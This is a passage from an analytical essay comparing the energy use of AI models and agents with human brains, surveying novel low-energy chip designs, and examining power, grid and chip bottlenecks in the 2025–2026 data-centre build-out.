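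Agents, which are models that work in a loop, use even more energy. An agent runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and decides what to do next, often dozens of times for one request. At every step it has to process the whole history of the job. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026), the programmer Simon Couch estimates that his median session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used 41 Wh, and that his median working day used 1,300 Wh.

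The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather uses the same tool more heavily. According to The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he typed 1,138 prompts in eight weeks, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this took about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. His median session used about 600 Wh.

Couch and Hausfather didn't meter electricity but counted the tokens in their logs and multiplied them by assumed energy rates, because Anthropic doesn't publish its own. Couch scaled up Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, used Anthropic's prices to divide the energy between reading and writing, and called the result "napkin math". In Hausfather's logs, 96% of the tokens were old context that the model re-read from a store of earlier results. He assumed that re-reading a token takes 10% as much energy as reading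 a new one, and also tried 1% and 25%.

*Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) measured the chip energy used by a coding agent with a much smaller model, which provides a partial check on Hausfather's estimates. Writing a token took 0.97 joules, reading a new one 0.03, and re-reading an old one 0.0014. Re-reading used about 4.5% as much energy as reading, which is within Hausfather's range. But at these rates, all his tokens would have used less than 6 kilowatt-hours. The size of the model probably explains most of the difference from his estimate, though nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that.

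We also have direct measurements of complete runs. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a small model on a consumer device used about 3.0 Wh for each coding task it failed and 0.35 Wh for each failed question that required web research. The coding tasks took up to 8 to 10 minutes and 50 to 60 calls to the model. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes a similar test of one agent running alone on a server with newer chips. Memory drew 14 watts, or 1% of the total, so the whole machine drew about 1,400 watts, roughly 70 times as much as a human brain. The graphics chips used only 56% of the energy and were nearly idle while the agent ran commands.

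### The same energy in a person

For some of these figures, the table shows how long the same energy could run a 20-watt brain or a whole body at 100 watts.

| Task | Energy | Brain at 20 W | Body at 100 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.3 Wh | 54 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Reasoning answer, chips only (Chung and colleagues) | 1.3 Wh | 4 minutes | 46 seconds |
| Failed coding task, small model (*AgentStop*) | 3.0 Wh | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
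| Claude Code session (Couch) | 41 Wh | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Code prompt (The Climate Brink) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

For most written answers, the model uses less energy than the person. Epoch AI's 500-token answer is about 375 words, which takes over nine minutes to type at 40 words a minute. The brain uses about 3.1 Wh in that time, not counting pauses to think, which is about ten times the model's 0.3 Wh. The person can use less energy than the model when they already know a one-word answer. Saying it takes two seconds and 40 joules of brain energy, while the model's typical answer uses 1,080 joules (0.3 Wh), although a one-word reply would use less.

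The energy used by people and models is closer on coding tasks. The tasks in *AgentStop* come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. Programmers estimated that about nine in ten of these problems would take an engineer less than an hour. An agent that fixed one using 3.0 Wh would use as much energy as a human brain does in nine minutes.

But agents often fail, and failed attempts use energy too. *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs* (2026) reports that only 6 of 48 attempts at such problems passed the checks, though it used another small model and included some hard problems. If each attempt took 3.0 Wh and one in eight succeeded, a working fix would take 24 Wh, which a brain uses in 72 minutes. The same model's developers report a success rate of 53.6% with different software around it, which would reduce the energy per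 fix to 5.6 Wh, or 17 minutes of brain use. The agent and the brain use roughly the same amount of energy on this task, and which uses less depends on how often the agent succeeds.

Hausfather's figures favour the person more. At 150 Wh, a prompt uses less energy than his brain only if it saves him more than seven and a half hours of thinking. His agents averaged 3.0 kWh a day, more than the 2.4 kWh a human body uses. They may well have done more than he could have in a day, since some of the work was large-scale data analysis, but he didn't measure how long it would have taken him.

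There is probably no fixed ratio between the energy an agent uses on a task and the energy a person uses. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that people's ratings of a task's difficulty correlated only weakly with the number of tokens agents used on it. An agent can use hundreds of thousands of tokens on a task that an engineer finds easy.

### Published comparisons of writing and programming

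The best-known comparison measures carbon emissions. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person for a page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less for an illustration. They assumed that a writer produces about 300 words an hour and counted the writer's share of national emissions during that time. For an American, this share includes emissions from driving, heating and everything else in an average life.

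The next table shows how much that choice affects the energy figure for a 250-word page, which would take 50 minutes at this speed. The last row uses the roughly 9 kilowatts that the United States consumes per person across all fuels and industries.

| What we count for the writer | Power | Energy per page | Compared with a 0.3 Wh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra power for a mental task | under 1 W | under 0.8 Wh | under 3 times |
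| Brain | 20 W | 17 Wh | 56 times |
| Body | 100 W | 83 Wh | 280 times |
| Average American's energy use | 9,000 W | 7,500 Wh | 25,000 times |

The main objection to the last row is that writers still heat their homes when a machine does the writing, and their brains use nearly the same power whatever they do. The first row, plus the energy used by the writer's computer, is a closer estimate of how much energy society saves when a model writes the page. A 50-watt laptop would use 42 Wh over those 50 minutes, 140 times as much as the model's answer. The brain's 20 watts is a better figure for comparing the brain and the model's hardware as designs.

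*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) found the opposite for programming. On problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, working with a language model produced about 33 times the emissions of working by hand. For the manual work, the paper counted the energy used for coding, testing and debugging over the time contestants spent, a much smaller total than a share of national emissions.

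Differences in quality make both results harder to interpret. For half of the Codeforces problems, the assisted method couldn't produce a complete solution, so the researchers added the time a person would need to finish it. Tomlinson's team compared a page written by a person with one written by a model, though a reader might prefer one to the other or find mistakes in it. An editor who spends five minutes correcting the model's page uses 1.7 Wh of brain energy, over five times as much as the model used to write it.

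### Training and upbringing

Altman said in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the week of the India AI Impact Summit, that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). Tom's Hardware reports that he called the usual comparison between AI queries and human thought "unfair", because a person needs 20 years of life and food to become intelligent, as well as everything humanity had learned before. He thought it fairer to compare the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer the same question, and said AI had probably caught up by that measure.

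A person using 100 watts consumes about 17.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, of which the brain uses 3.5. The largest AI training runs in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 working at 35% of its peak performs about 3.5 × 10^14 operations per second on 700 watts, or 5 × 10^11 per joule. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would use 10^15 joules, or 280 gigawatt-hours, about 16,000 times as much as the person uses in twenty years.

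According to Ostrovsky, the final training of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans does in a year. At 9 kilowatts per person, that is about 315 gigawatt-hours. Developing the model took more energy than the final training alone. In Epoch AI's data for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, the final run accounted for less than a quarter of the computation used for research and development. If the same was true of Grok 4, developing it took at least as much energy as 64,000 upbringings, not counting cooling.

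So Altman was right that raising a person takes a lot of energy, but training a leading model takes vastly more. His case has to depend on copying. A company can run a trained model on any number of chips, but every doctor has to go through childhood and medical school separately. If the model served a billion people, about as many as use ChatGPT each week, its final training would come to 280 Wh per user, which a human body uses in under three hours. The advantage shrinks if few people use the model or if the company replaces it after a year. An educated person may work for 40 years.

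MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the comparison. One reply is that parents don't feed children in order to produce workers, and the children will eat whether or not anyone trains a model. Training uses additional energy, so it would be a mistake to count the food as a saving. Altman also appeals to humanity's accumulated learning. If we count the energy that earlier generations used to work out science toward a person's total, we should count it toward the model's too, because the model learned the same science from their writing.

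The measurements better support his claim about answering questions. For a few hundred words of text, they support it whether we count the energy used by the brain alone or by the whole body. They don't support it for every task, and the clearest exception is the long agent runs that many programmers now rely on.

### Are today's machines hopelessly inefficient?

A language model writing text can use less power per user than a human brain, because a chip that serves many users divides its power among them. Qwen 3 32B used 0.15 joules per token at the largest batch that fitted in memory, so a conversation at ten tokens a second would take 1.5 watts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, used about 2.4 joules per token in a measurement that Oviedo and colleagues cite, or 24 watts at the same speed. These figures cover only the chips. Doubling them to account for the rest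 of the data centre gives 3 watts for Qwen and 48 watts for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 20 watts for the brain.

The comparison favors the machine in one respect, because the brain's energy also goes to seeing, controlling a body and learning from what happens while it writes. Energy use can't be compared on tasks the machine can't do. A brain also learns its skills with far less energy than a training run uses, although this compares one person with one model, and the advantage shrinks when millions of people share the model.

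These measurements weaken the version of the energy claim that calls for a different kind of machine, because it depends on brains using far less energy than chips for the same work. The measured gap is modest, and whether the person or the model uses less energy depends on the task. Where the person clearly uses less, as in some agent runs, part of the model's extra energy goes to failed attempts and repeated reading, which better software could reduce without a new kind of chip.

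The scarcity version of the claim still stands, because it depends on the total amount of work. Bahi calculates that a billion short answers a day would draw about 14 megawatts on average, a small part of what one large data centre draws. If a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day at 150 Wh per task, the agents would draw about 63 gigawatts on average, nearly as much as the forecasting firm Gartner expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2026.

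## Measurements and experiments on chips: lowering the energy per operation

A task can take less energy if software reduces the number of operations or chips use less energy for each one. At the yearly rate in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), chips would become about 29 times as energy-efficient in ten years. Several groups are trying to get a comparable gain in one step with hardware that works differently.

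### Where the steady gains came from

NVIDIA's specifications show that the energy per operation of its chips has improved unevenly. The figures below assume dense 16-bit arithmetic at each chip's peak rate and maximum power.

| Chip | Year | Manufacturing process | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 0.07 × 10^12 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 0.42 × 10^12 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 0.78 × 10^12 |
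| H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 2.25 × 10^12 |

The biggest jump, a factor of six in one year, came with almost no change in the transistors. The V100 introduced tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small tables of numbers. An ordinary processor has to fetch and decode an instruction for each operation, which can use more energy than the operation itself. A tensor core does dozens of multiplications and additions per instruction. Since 2017, NVIDIA's 16-bit efficiency has grown by about 27% a year, well below Epoch AI's trend. It fell to 1.8 × 10^12 with the later Blackwell Ultra, which NVIDIA designed mainly for 4-bit work.

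Shorter numbers save energy because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter. Smaller transistors save energy because they need less charge to switch. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the growth in performance to better manufacturing, rising transistor counts and designs specialised for AI.

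In a 2023 talk, Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, estimated that a single chip had become about 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to specialised instructions, 2.5 to smaller transistors, and 2 to sparsity. These are a company's figures for speed. Power per chip roughly tripled over the same period, so the gain per joule was closer to a factor of 330. But if he is even roughly right, most of the gain came from changes in how chips compute.

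Measured gains on real models are smaller than the specifications for shorter numbers suggest. Chung and colleagues found that a B200 used less energy than an H100 in 88% of their comparisons on language models, with a median saving of 35%, close to the prediction in the table. The median saving was only 15% for generating images and 4% for video. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers raised energy use in all seven comparisons with small batches, because converting the numbers took extra work and the chip was partly idle. In batches of 65 to 256, the switch usually saved energy, but the median saving was only 11%.

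NVIDIA reports a larger gain from 4-bit arithmetic. On a 70-billion-parameter model, a B200 produced up to four times as many tokens per second as an H100. If both chips drew their maximum power, the B200 would produce up to 2.8 times as many tokens per joule.

### The cost of moving a number

In 2014 Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford University, published estimates of the energy used by basic operations on 45-nanometre chips. His memory figures are for 64 bits, and the table divides them by four. A picojoule is 10^-12 joules.

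| Step | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Add two 16-bit numbers | 0.4 |
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | about 1 |
| Fetch 16 bits from a small memory on the chip (8 kilobytes) | 2.5 |
| Fetch 16 bits from a larger memory on the chip (1 megabyte) | 25 |
| Fetch 16 bits from a separate memory chip | 325 to 650 |

Fetching a number from a separate chip takes hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. Most of that energy goes into charging long wires, so the total depends heavily on how far the number has to travel.

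AI chips now have stacks of memory in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA researchers estimated in 2017 that reading from such a stack takes about 4 picojoules per bit, or 64 picojoules for a 16-bit number. When a model with 8 billion parameters serves a single user, reading every parameter once for each token would use about 0.5 joules. The arithmetic for that token would use about 0.01 joules at the H100's peak efficiency.

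Chip designers can reduce the energy used in fetching data in two ways. They can make the chip use each number it fetches many times, as tensor cores and large batches do. Or they can put the memory so close to the arithmetic that fetching takes little energy, as in the brain.

### The rest of the data centre

A more efficient processor saves only part of a site's power. Epoch AI estimates that for every watt an AI chip draws at peak, the rest of its server draws 0.53 watts. Network switches and other computing equipment add 14% to the server's total, and cooling and electrical losses add 40% to the combined total. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for each watt the chip draws (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4), so the chips account for about 40% of its power.

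The estimate relies mainly on specifications for one NVIDIA system, and the AI chips' share of the energy varies between sites. Chung and colleagues put it at 50% to 70%, and Google measured 58% for Gemini.

Suppose a new chip did the same work with a hundredth of the energy. If the other computing equipment drew as much power as before and cooling shrank in proportion, the site would need 1.06 watts instead of 2.44, a reduction by a factor of 2.3. To do much better, engineers would also have to make the other equipment more efficient or need less of it.

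### Memory beside the arithmetic

IBM's NorthPole is a research chip with 256 small cores, each with its own memory. The chip has 224 megabytes of memory in total, and a model's parameters stay in that memory while the model runs. Since a language model is far too big for one chip, IBM spreads its layers over many. Each chip does its part of the calculation and passes a short list of numbers to the next.

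Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards. The system produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or 42 tokens per joule. According to IBM's headline comparison, that was 73 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 produced.

But the H100 was serving one user at a time, whereas NorthPole was serving 28. The most efficient graphics chip in the test was NVIDIA's smaller L4, which produced 19 tokens per joule with a batch of 64. NorthPole produced only 2.2 times as many tokens per joule as the L4, though its users waited far less for each token. IBM measured the power of its own cards but assumed a fixed power for each graphics chip, and it left out the servers' power on both sides. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers for some steps that the graphics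 chips did in 16 bits. However, IBM made NorthPole with an older 12-nanometre process, so a modern version would probably be more efficient.

The advantage disappeared on a larger model. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 cards in six servers. It drew 10 kilowatts and produced 10,341 tokens a second, or about 1 joule per token, this time counting the whole servers. Including the servers explains part of the increase. Idle hardware is another reason. The calculation passes through 81 stages, but the memory could hold only 28 conversations, each occupying one stage at a time, so at least 53 stages were idle at any moment.

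Intel's Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip. Each of its 120 cores stores the state of its own artificial neurons, and a neuron sends a message only when its output isn't zero. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million parameters to run on the chip. Nearly all the model's parameters are −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scaling factor, so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. The model also keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word, as a transformer does, so the energy per token stays the same however long the text is.

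Loihi 2 used 0.405 joules for each token it generated. Two transformers of similar size used at least 0.72 and 0.79 joules on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices. That is a saving of a little under twofold, but the models weren't equally good. On six language tests, the original version of the Loihi 2 model averaged 39.6%, while one of the transformers averaged 51.1%. Loihi 2 had a much larger energy advantage over an H100 generating text for a single user. But when processing a long prompt with the same model, the H100 used about a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2.

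Intel's system also proved much less efficient at scale than expected. From a test of one block of the model on one chip, Abreu and colleagues had estimated 0.059 joules per token. When they ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips and measured the power, the energy per token was seven times as high. This excludes the layers that turn words into numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips. Abreu and colleagues call the work preliminary and expect to recover much of the loss. On a language model, the measured efficiency gain over a comparable device was about twofold. Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, credit chips like Loihi with a 1,000-fold gain, but their summary doesn't specify the task or the machine used for comparison.

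The table compares both chips with the B200 running Qwen 3 32B in Chung's tests. The last column divides the energy per token by the number of parameters, to allow for the different model sizes.

| System | Model size | What the energy covers | Joules per token | Joules per token per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, one user | 0.37 billion | chips, some layers missing | 0.405 | 1.1 |
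| NorthPole, 28 users | 3 billion | cards | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| NorthPole, 28 users | 8 billion | whole servers | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| B200, 512 users | 32 billion | graphics chip | 0.151 | 0.005 |

Even with its figure doubled to account for the rest of the data centre, the B200 would still be far ahead of the NorthPole system running an 8-billion-parameter model. It would roughly tie with NorthPole on the smaller model, for which IBM counted only the cards. NorthPole and Loihi 2 are better when a single user needs an answer quickly or a device has to run on a battery, but neither has matched a current graphics chip at serving a large model to many people.

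Tests on small models also make graphics chips look less efficient than they are. On H100s, *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter model used only 7.3 times as much energy per token as a 1-billion-parameter model, so the small model used almost ten times as much energy per parameter. A rival chip that beats an H100 on a small model may therefore do so because the H100 runs small models inefficiently.

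### Multiplying with electric currents

Analogue in-memory computing goes further and does the arithmetic in the memory itself, using voltages and conductances as Hinton proposed for mortal computation. Each memory cell holds one parameter and multiplies its input by it, so the parameters never move. The currents from many cells then add up in a shared wire.

In the best-known demonstration, published in *Nature* in 2023, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM built a chip with 35 million cells and used five such chips to run a speech-recognition network with 45 million parameters. They measured up to 12.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, about four times the H100's peak with 8-bit numbers. But the chip lacked the digital circuits needed for some steps between the multiplications, so other hardware handled those steps. NVIDIA now claims slightly more operations per joule for a whole site of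 Rubin chips training with 4-bit numbers, although its figure is a peak and IBM's was measured.

Scaling up would be difficult. At the same density, a 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly 8,000 of IBM's chips. Analogue currents are also noisy, and converting them to digital numbers for the next step takes energy. More precise conversion takes more energy, which reduces the saving.

In 2025, Nathan Leroux and colleagues reported a much larger saving in *Nature Computational Science*. They designed analogue circuits for attention, the step in which a transformer uses information from earlier words. In simulations, they found that the circuits could use up to 10,000 times less energy than graphics chips, and the model performed about as well as GPT-2. The saving applies only to attention, so if attention accounts for a fifth of a model's energy use, the circuits could cut the total by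 at most a fifth.

### Using noise to generate samples

Thermodynamic computing uses the random fluctuations that ordinary chips use energy to suppress. It suits diffusion models, which produce an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. A graphics chip calculates each random choice with ordinary arithmetic. A thermodynamic chip would use circuits that flip between 0 and 1 at random, with neighbouring circuits making one value or the other more likely. The network would settle into likely patterns as it fluctuated, and these patterns would be its samples.

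The start-up Extropic proposes a chip of this kind, made from ordinary transistors. Its paper (*npj Unconventional Computing*, 2026, as cited in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, 2026) claims that the design could match a graphics chip on a simple test, generating tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing, with about 10,000 times less energy. Extropic had built and measured the circuit that produces random bits, but calculated the energy of the full machine from a model of the design.

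Other work in the field is at a similar stage. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes a working machine with only eight circuits that drew random samples and inverted small matrices. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) produced images resembling handwritten digits in a digital simulation of the hardware. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) gives a theoretical energy saving of about ten million times for a full-size image model and says that "the remaining work is engineering". That seems optimistic, since only that engineering can show whether a real device would achieve the saving.

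Pairing a thermodynamic chip with a graphics chip also limits the energy savings. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes a design in which random circuits draw the samples but a graphics chip still runs the neural network at every step, so the graphics chip's energy use remains no matter how efficient the random circuits are. Language models have even less to gain from faster sampling alone, because they make one random choice per token after billions of arithmetic operations.

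### Recovering the energy of each signal

Vaire Computing, a British start-up, is working on reversible logic, which could in principle get below the Landauer limit. Its early savings would come instead from reusing the energy that charges a circuit's wires, which an ordinary circuit loses. Vaire's circuits raise the voltage gradually and then return most of the charge to an oscillating circuit, which stores it for the next cycle.

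In 2025 the company reported that a test chip had recovered some, but less than half, of the energy used by a simple adder. Its long-term goal is a 4,000-fold saving, which it expects to take 10 to 15 years. The company hasn't run a language model on its hardware, so the energy needed for that task can't yet be compared with a graphics chip's.

The method depends on running circuits slowly. The energy lost in charging a wire is inversely proportional to the time taken, so a circuit that runs ten times more slowly loses about a tenth as much per signal. But it then takes ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time.

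### A breakthrough in energy or in computing?

If any of these projects succeeded on a large model, it would relieve a shortage of power, but the breakthrough would be in computing. NorthPole changes where a computer stores its data, Loihi 2 needed a language model with a different design, and Extropic would need new kinds of model as well as new chips. Reversible logic comes closest to a pure energy saving because it would carry out the same logical steps with less heat, but it also requires a new way of building circuits.

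Success with brain-like hardware would support the version of the claim that calls for a different kind of machine. So far, the large energy savings are for small tasks or exist only in simulation, and the measured savings on language models are small or depend on serving few users. Ordinary chips have meanwhile kept improving. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the energy used per AI task is falling at a rate unmatched in the history of energy. Data centres' total electricity use still rose 17% in 2025 because people gave them more work.

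Some of the new designs would also save energy by using more silicon. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI would need 440 NorthPole cards in 28 servers, while Chung's team ran the same model on a single B200. Reversible circuits would also need more silicon, because they run slowly. A company with spare chips and no spare power might accept that exchange, but one waiting for chips would be worse off.

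## The record of the data-centre build-out: shortages of power and of chips

Electricity and chips reach a data centre through separate supply chains that seldom deliver at the same time, so a company can end up with chips it can't power or with unused electricity. The scarcity version of the energy claim is that electricity now arrives later than chips.

### From power plant to chip

At the power plant, a transformer raises the voltage to hundreds of thousands of volts, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current and so loses less as heat. Transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation near the data centre, where more transformers lower the voltage. At the site, batteries cover short interruptions, and converters lower the voltage in steps to the one volt or so that a chip needs. The site also runs fans, pumps and chillers to remove heat.

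The longest delays come before the electricity reaches the site. Power flows along every path open to it, so a new power plant or a large new customer changes the load on lines many miles away. Before allowing a connection, the grid operator must study those changes and decide what to upgrade. Gillett reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*, says new transmission lines are five to ten years away. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and American buyers have recently waited two years or more for one.

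The data centres themselves take less time to build. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale site can take two years or less. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026) that Amazon has finished some data centres in eight months. A developer can therefore finish a building and still be unable to run it.

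### Too little electricity, or too few connections?

Since 2000, the power supplied to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year and the capacity of the grid by 2%, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). The gap between these rates overstates the strain on the grid, because data centres took only about 5% of its capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% therefore uses up about 1% of the grid's capacity each year, or half of what the grid adds. Other customers need some of the rest, though, and at these rates the data centres' share would more than double by 2030. Howden calculates that keeping the share at 5% would require data centres to get up to 58% of their power from outside the grid, which it thinks unlikely.

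Epoch AI estimates that AI accounts for only a few percent of US electricity use, less than lighting does. This fits Gillett's view that the shortage is one of connections. Wholesale electricity prices in Texas also fit this view. Wood Mackenzie puts them at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, lower than we would expect if energy were scarce.

But that price is also too low to pay for new gas plants, which need $78 to $100. As Works in Progress explains, a grid operator calls on the cheapest plants first and pays every plant the price of the most expensive one it needs. Data centres could afford a price high enough to attract new plants, but other customers would have to pay it too, and Wood Mackenzie expects a political outcry if prices rise that far. The firm estimates that America needs 16.4 gigawatts of new gas capacity a year until 2035, four times what it added each year from 2023 to 2025.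 PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, has 78 gigawatts of committed data-centre demand but only 36 gigawatts of dependable new generation in its pipeline.

So grid connections are the more immediate shortage, and generation could also fall short within a few years. Ordinary gas plants, wires and transformers would relieve both shortages, without the kind of breakthrough Altman described.

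### The case that power binds

Some of the best evidence comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In a podcast interview in autumn 2025, he said that his problem wasn't the supply of chips, and that he might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He had little reason to exaggerate, because idle chips embarrass a company that has spent billions on them. He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling, which a company can lack even in a country with plenty of electricity.

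In January 2026 Elon Musk predicted that the industry would soon make more chips than it could turn on, except in China, perhaps by the end of the year. Musk builds data centres and knows the problem first-hand, but he also has an interest in the answer, because he wants to put data centres in orbit, where they wouldn't need a grid.

A company that can't wait for the grid can generate its own power, but it then has to wait for equipment. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas generators, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to make steam that drives a second turbine. Patel says Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. His interviewer recalled Musk saying that the wait for one type of turbine blade runs beyond 2030. According to Patel, people who foresaw the shortage reserved turbines early and can now charge a premium for them, which suggests that the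 shortage is real.

*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that local opposition and shortages of equipment and skilled labour also threaten projects, even those backed by the largest technology companies. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site at Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers. For comparison, the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss their developers' one-to-two-year schedules. According to Arshad, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026.

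Opposition to higher bills has some basis. Arshad cites researchers at Cornell University who estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025. Across the four grids they studied, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

### The pause in Texas

Texas has gone furthest in restricting data centres. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's regulators to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection and to connect no more until the audits were finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists what the developers must disclose, including their finances, owners, water use and expected demand for power. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 megawatts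 or more. It also postponed "Batch Zero", its first study of many large customers as a group.

On 21 September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. The state began issuing them again in mid-November, but as of 28 November National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public sign that ERCOT had resumed connections. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December.

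Before the pause, large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Data centres made up about 90% of the requests. McEntush (2026) reports in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the total was only 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024. McEntush explains that developers apply at several sites for one project, and that many have no customer yet. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally gave its top status to 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts. It put another 158, totalling 127.9 gigawatts, in a lower tier and left 373, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, out of Batch Zero.

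Most of the 474 gigawatts is therefore weak evidence of demand. But even the projects with top status would use nearly three-quarters as much power as the ERCOT grid does at its peak, so Texas has a serious problem.

Governor Abbott's pause on data centre approvals in Texas could delay about 300 large data centres, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says the order may not cover sites in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generate all their own power. Abbott cited grid reliability, water, household bills and quality of life as reasons for the pause. A fusion plant might help with reliability and bills, but it would also have to wait for a grid connection.

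### The case that chips and memory bind

Patel thinks the main bottleneck has moved from power back to chips and will stay there until at least 2030. His argument for the later years starts with the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and they cost $300 million to $400 million each.

Manufacturers make many chips on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The processors for one gigawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin systems take about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips raise this to about 2 million. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips therefore takes about three and a half machines working for a year.

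ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year. Patel expects it to make only a little over 100 a year by 2030, because thousands of specialised suppliers would have to expand too. By then the world would have about 700 machines, which could make enough chips for 200 gigawatts of new data centres a year if none of the chips went into phones or laptops.

Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts of chips a year is very high. By his count, the industry is adding about 20 gigawatts in America in 2026. He counts only the power that reaches the servers, so once cooling and other losses are included, 200 gigawatts of chips would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of new supply every year. The United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage in 2025, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. If chipmakers came anywhere near Patel's ceiling, electricity could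 easily become the bottleneck again.

Patel's case is stronger for the next two years, when chip factories are the limit. A factory takes two to three years to build. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new ones until prices had soared. He doesn't expect much new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix, the largest memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030, although it benefits when customers fear a long shortage and sign long contracts.

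AI chips make the shortage worse because their stacked, high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. A stack in a Rubin system supplies about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge would supply 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, about a twentieth as much at best, and would leave the processor idle most of the time. By March 2026 the price of memory had tripled, and memory made up about 30% of the largest technology companies' spending on new equipment and buildings.

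Patel also doubts that older factories could make up the difference. A large model runs on many chips at once, and sending data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. If each chip does less, the model needs more of them and loses more time to communication. He says NVIDIA's Blackwell chips ran two large Chinese models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation in some conditions, although the two generations use similar transistors.

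The times below, however, do not all favour his view that silicon is the slower chain.

| What has to happen | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Build a data centre | 8 months to 2 years | Patel; Epoch AI |
| Build a chip factory | 2 to 3 years | Patel |
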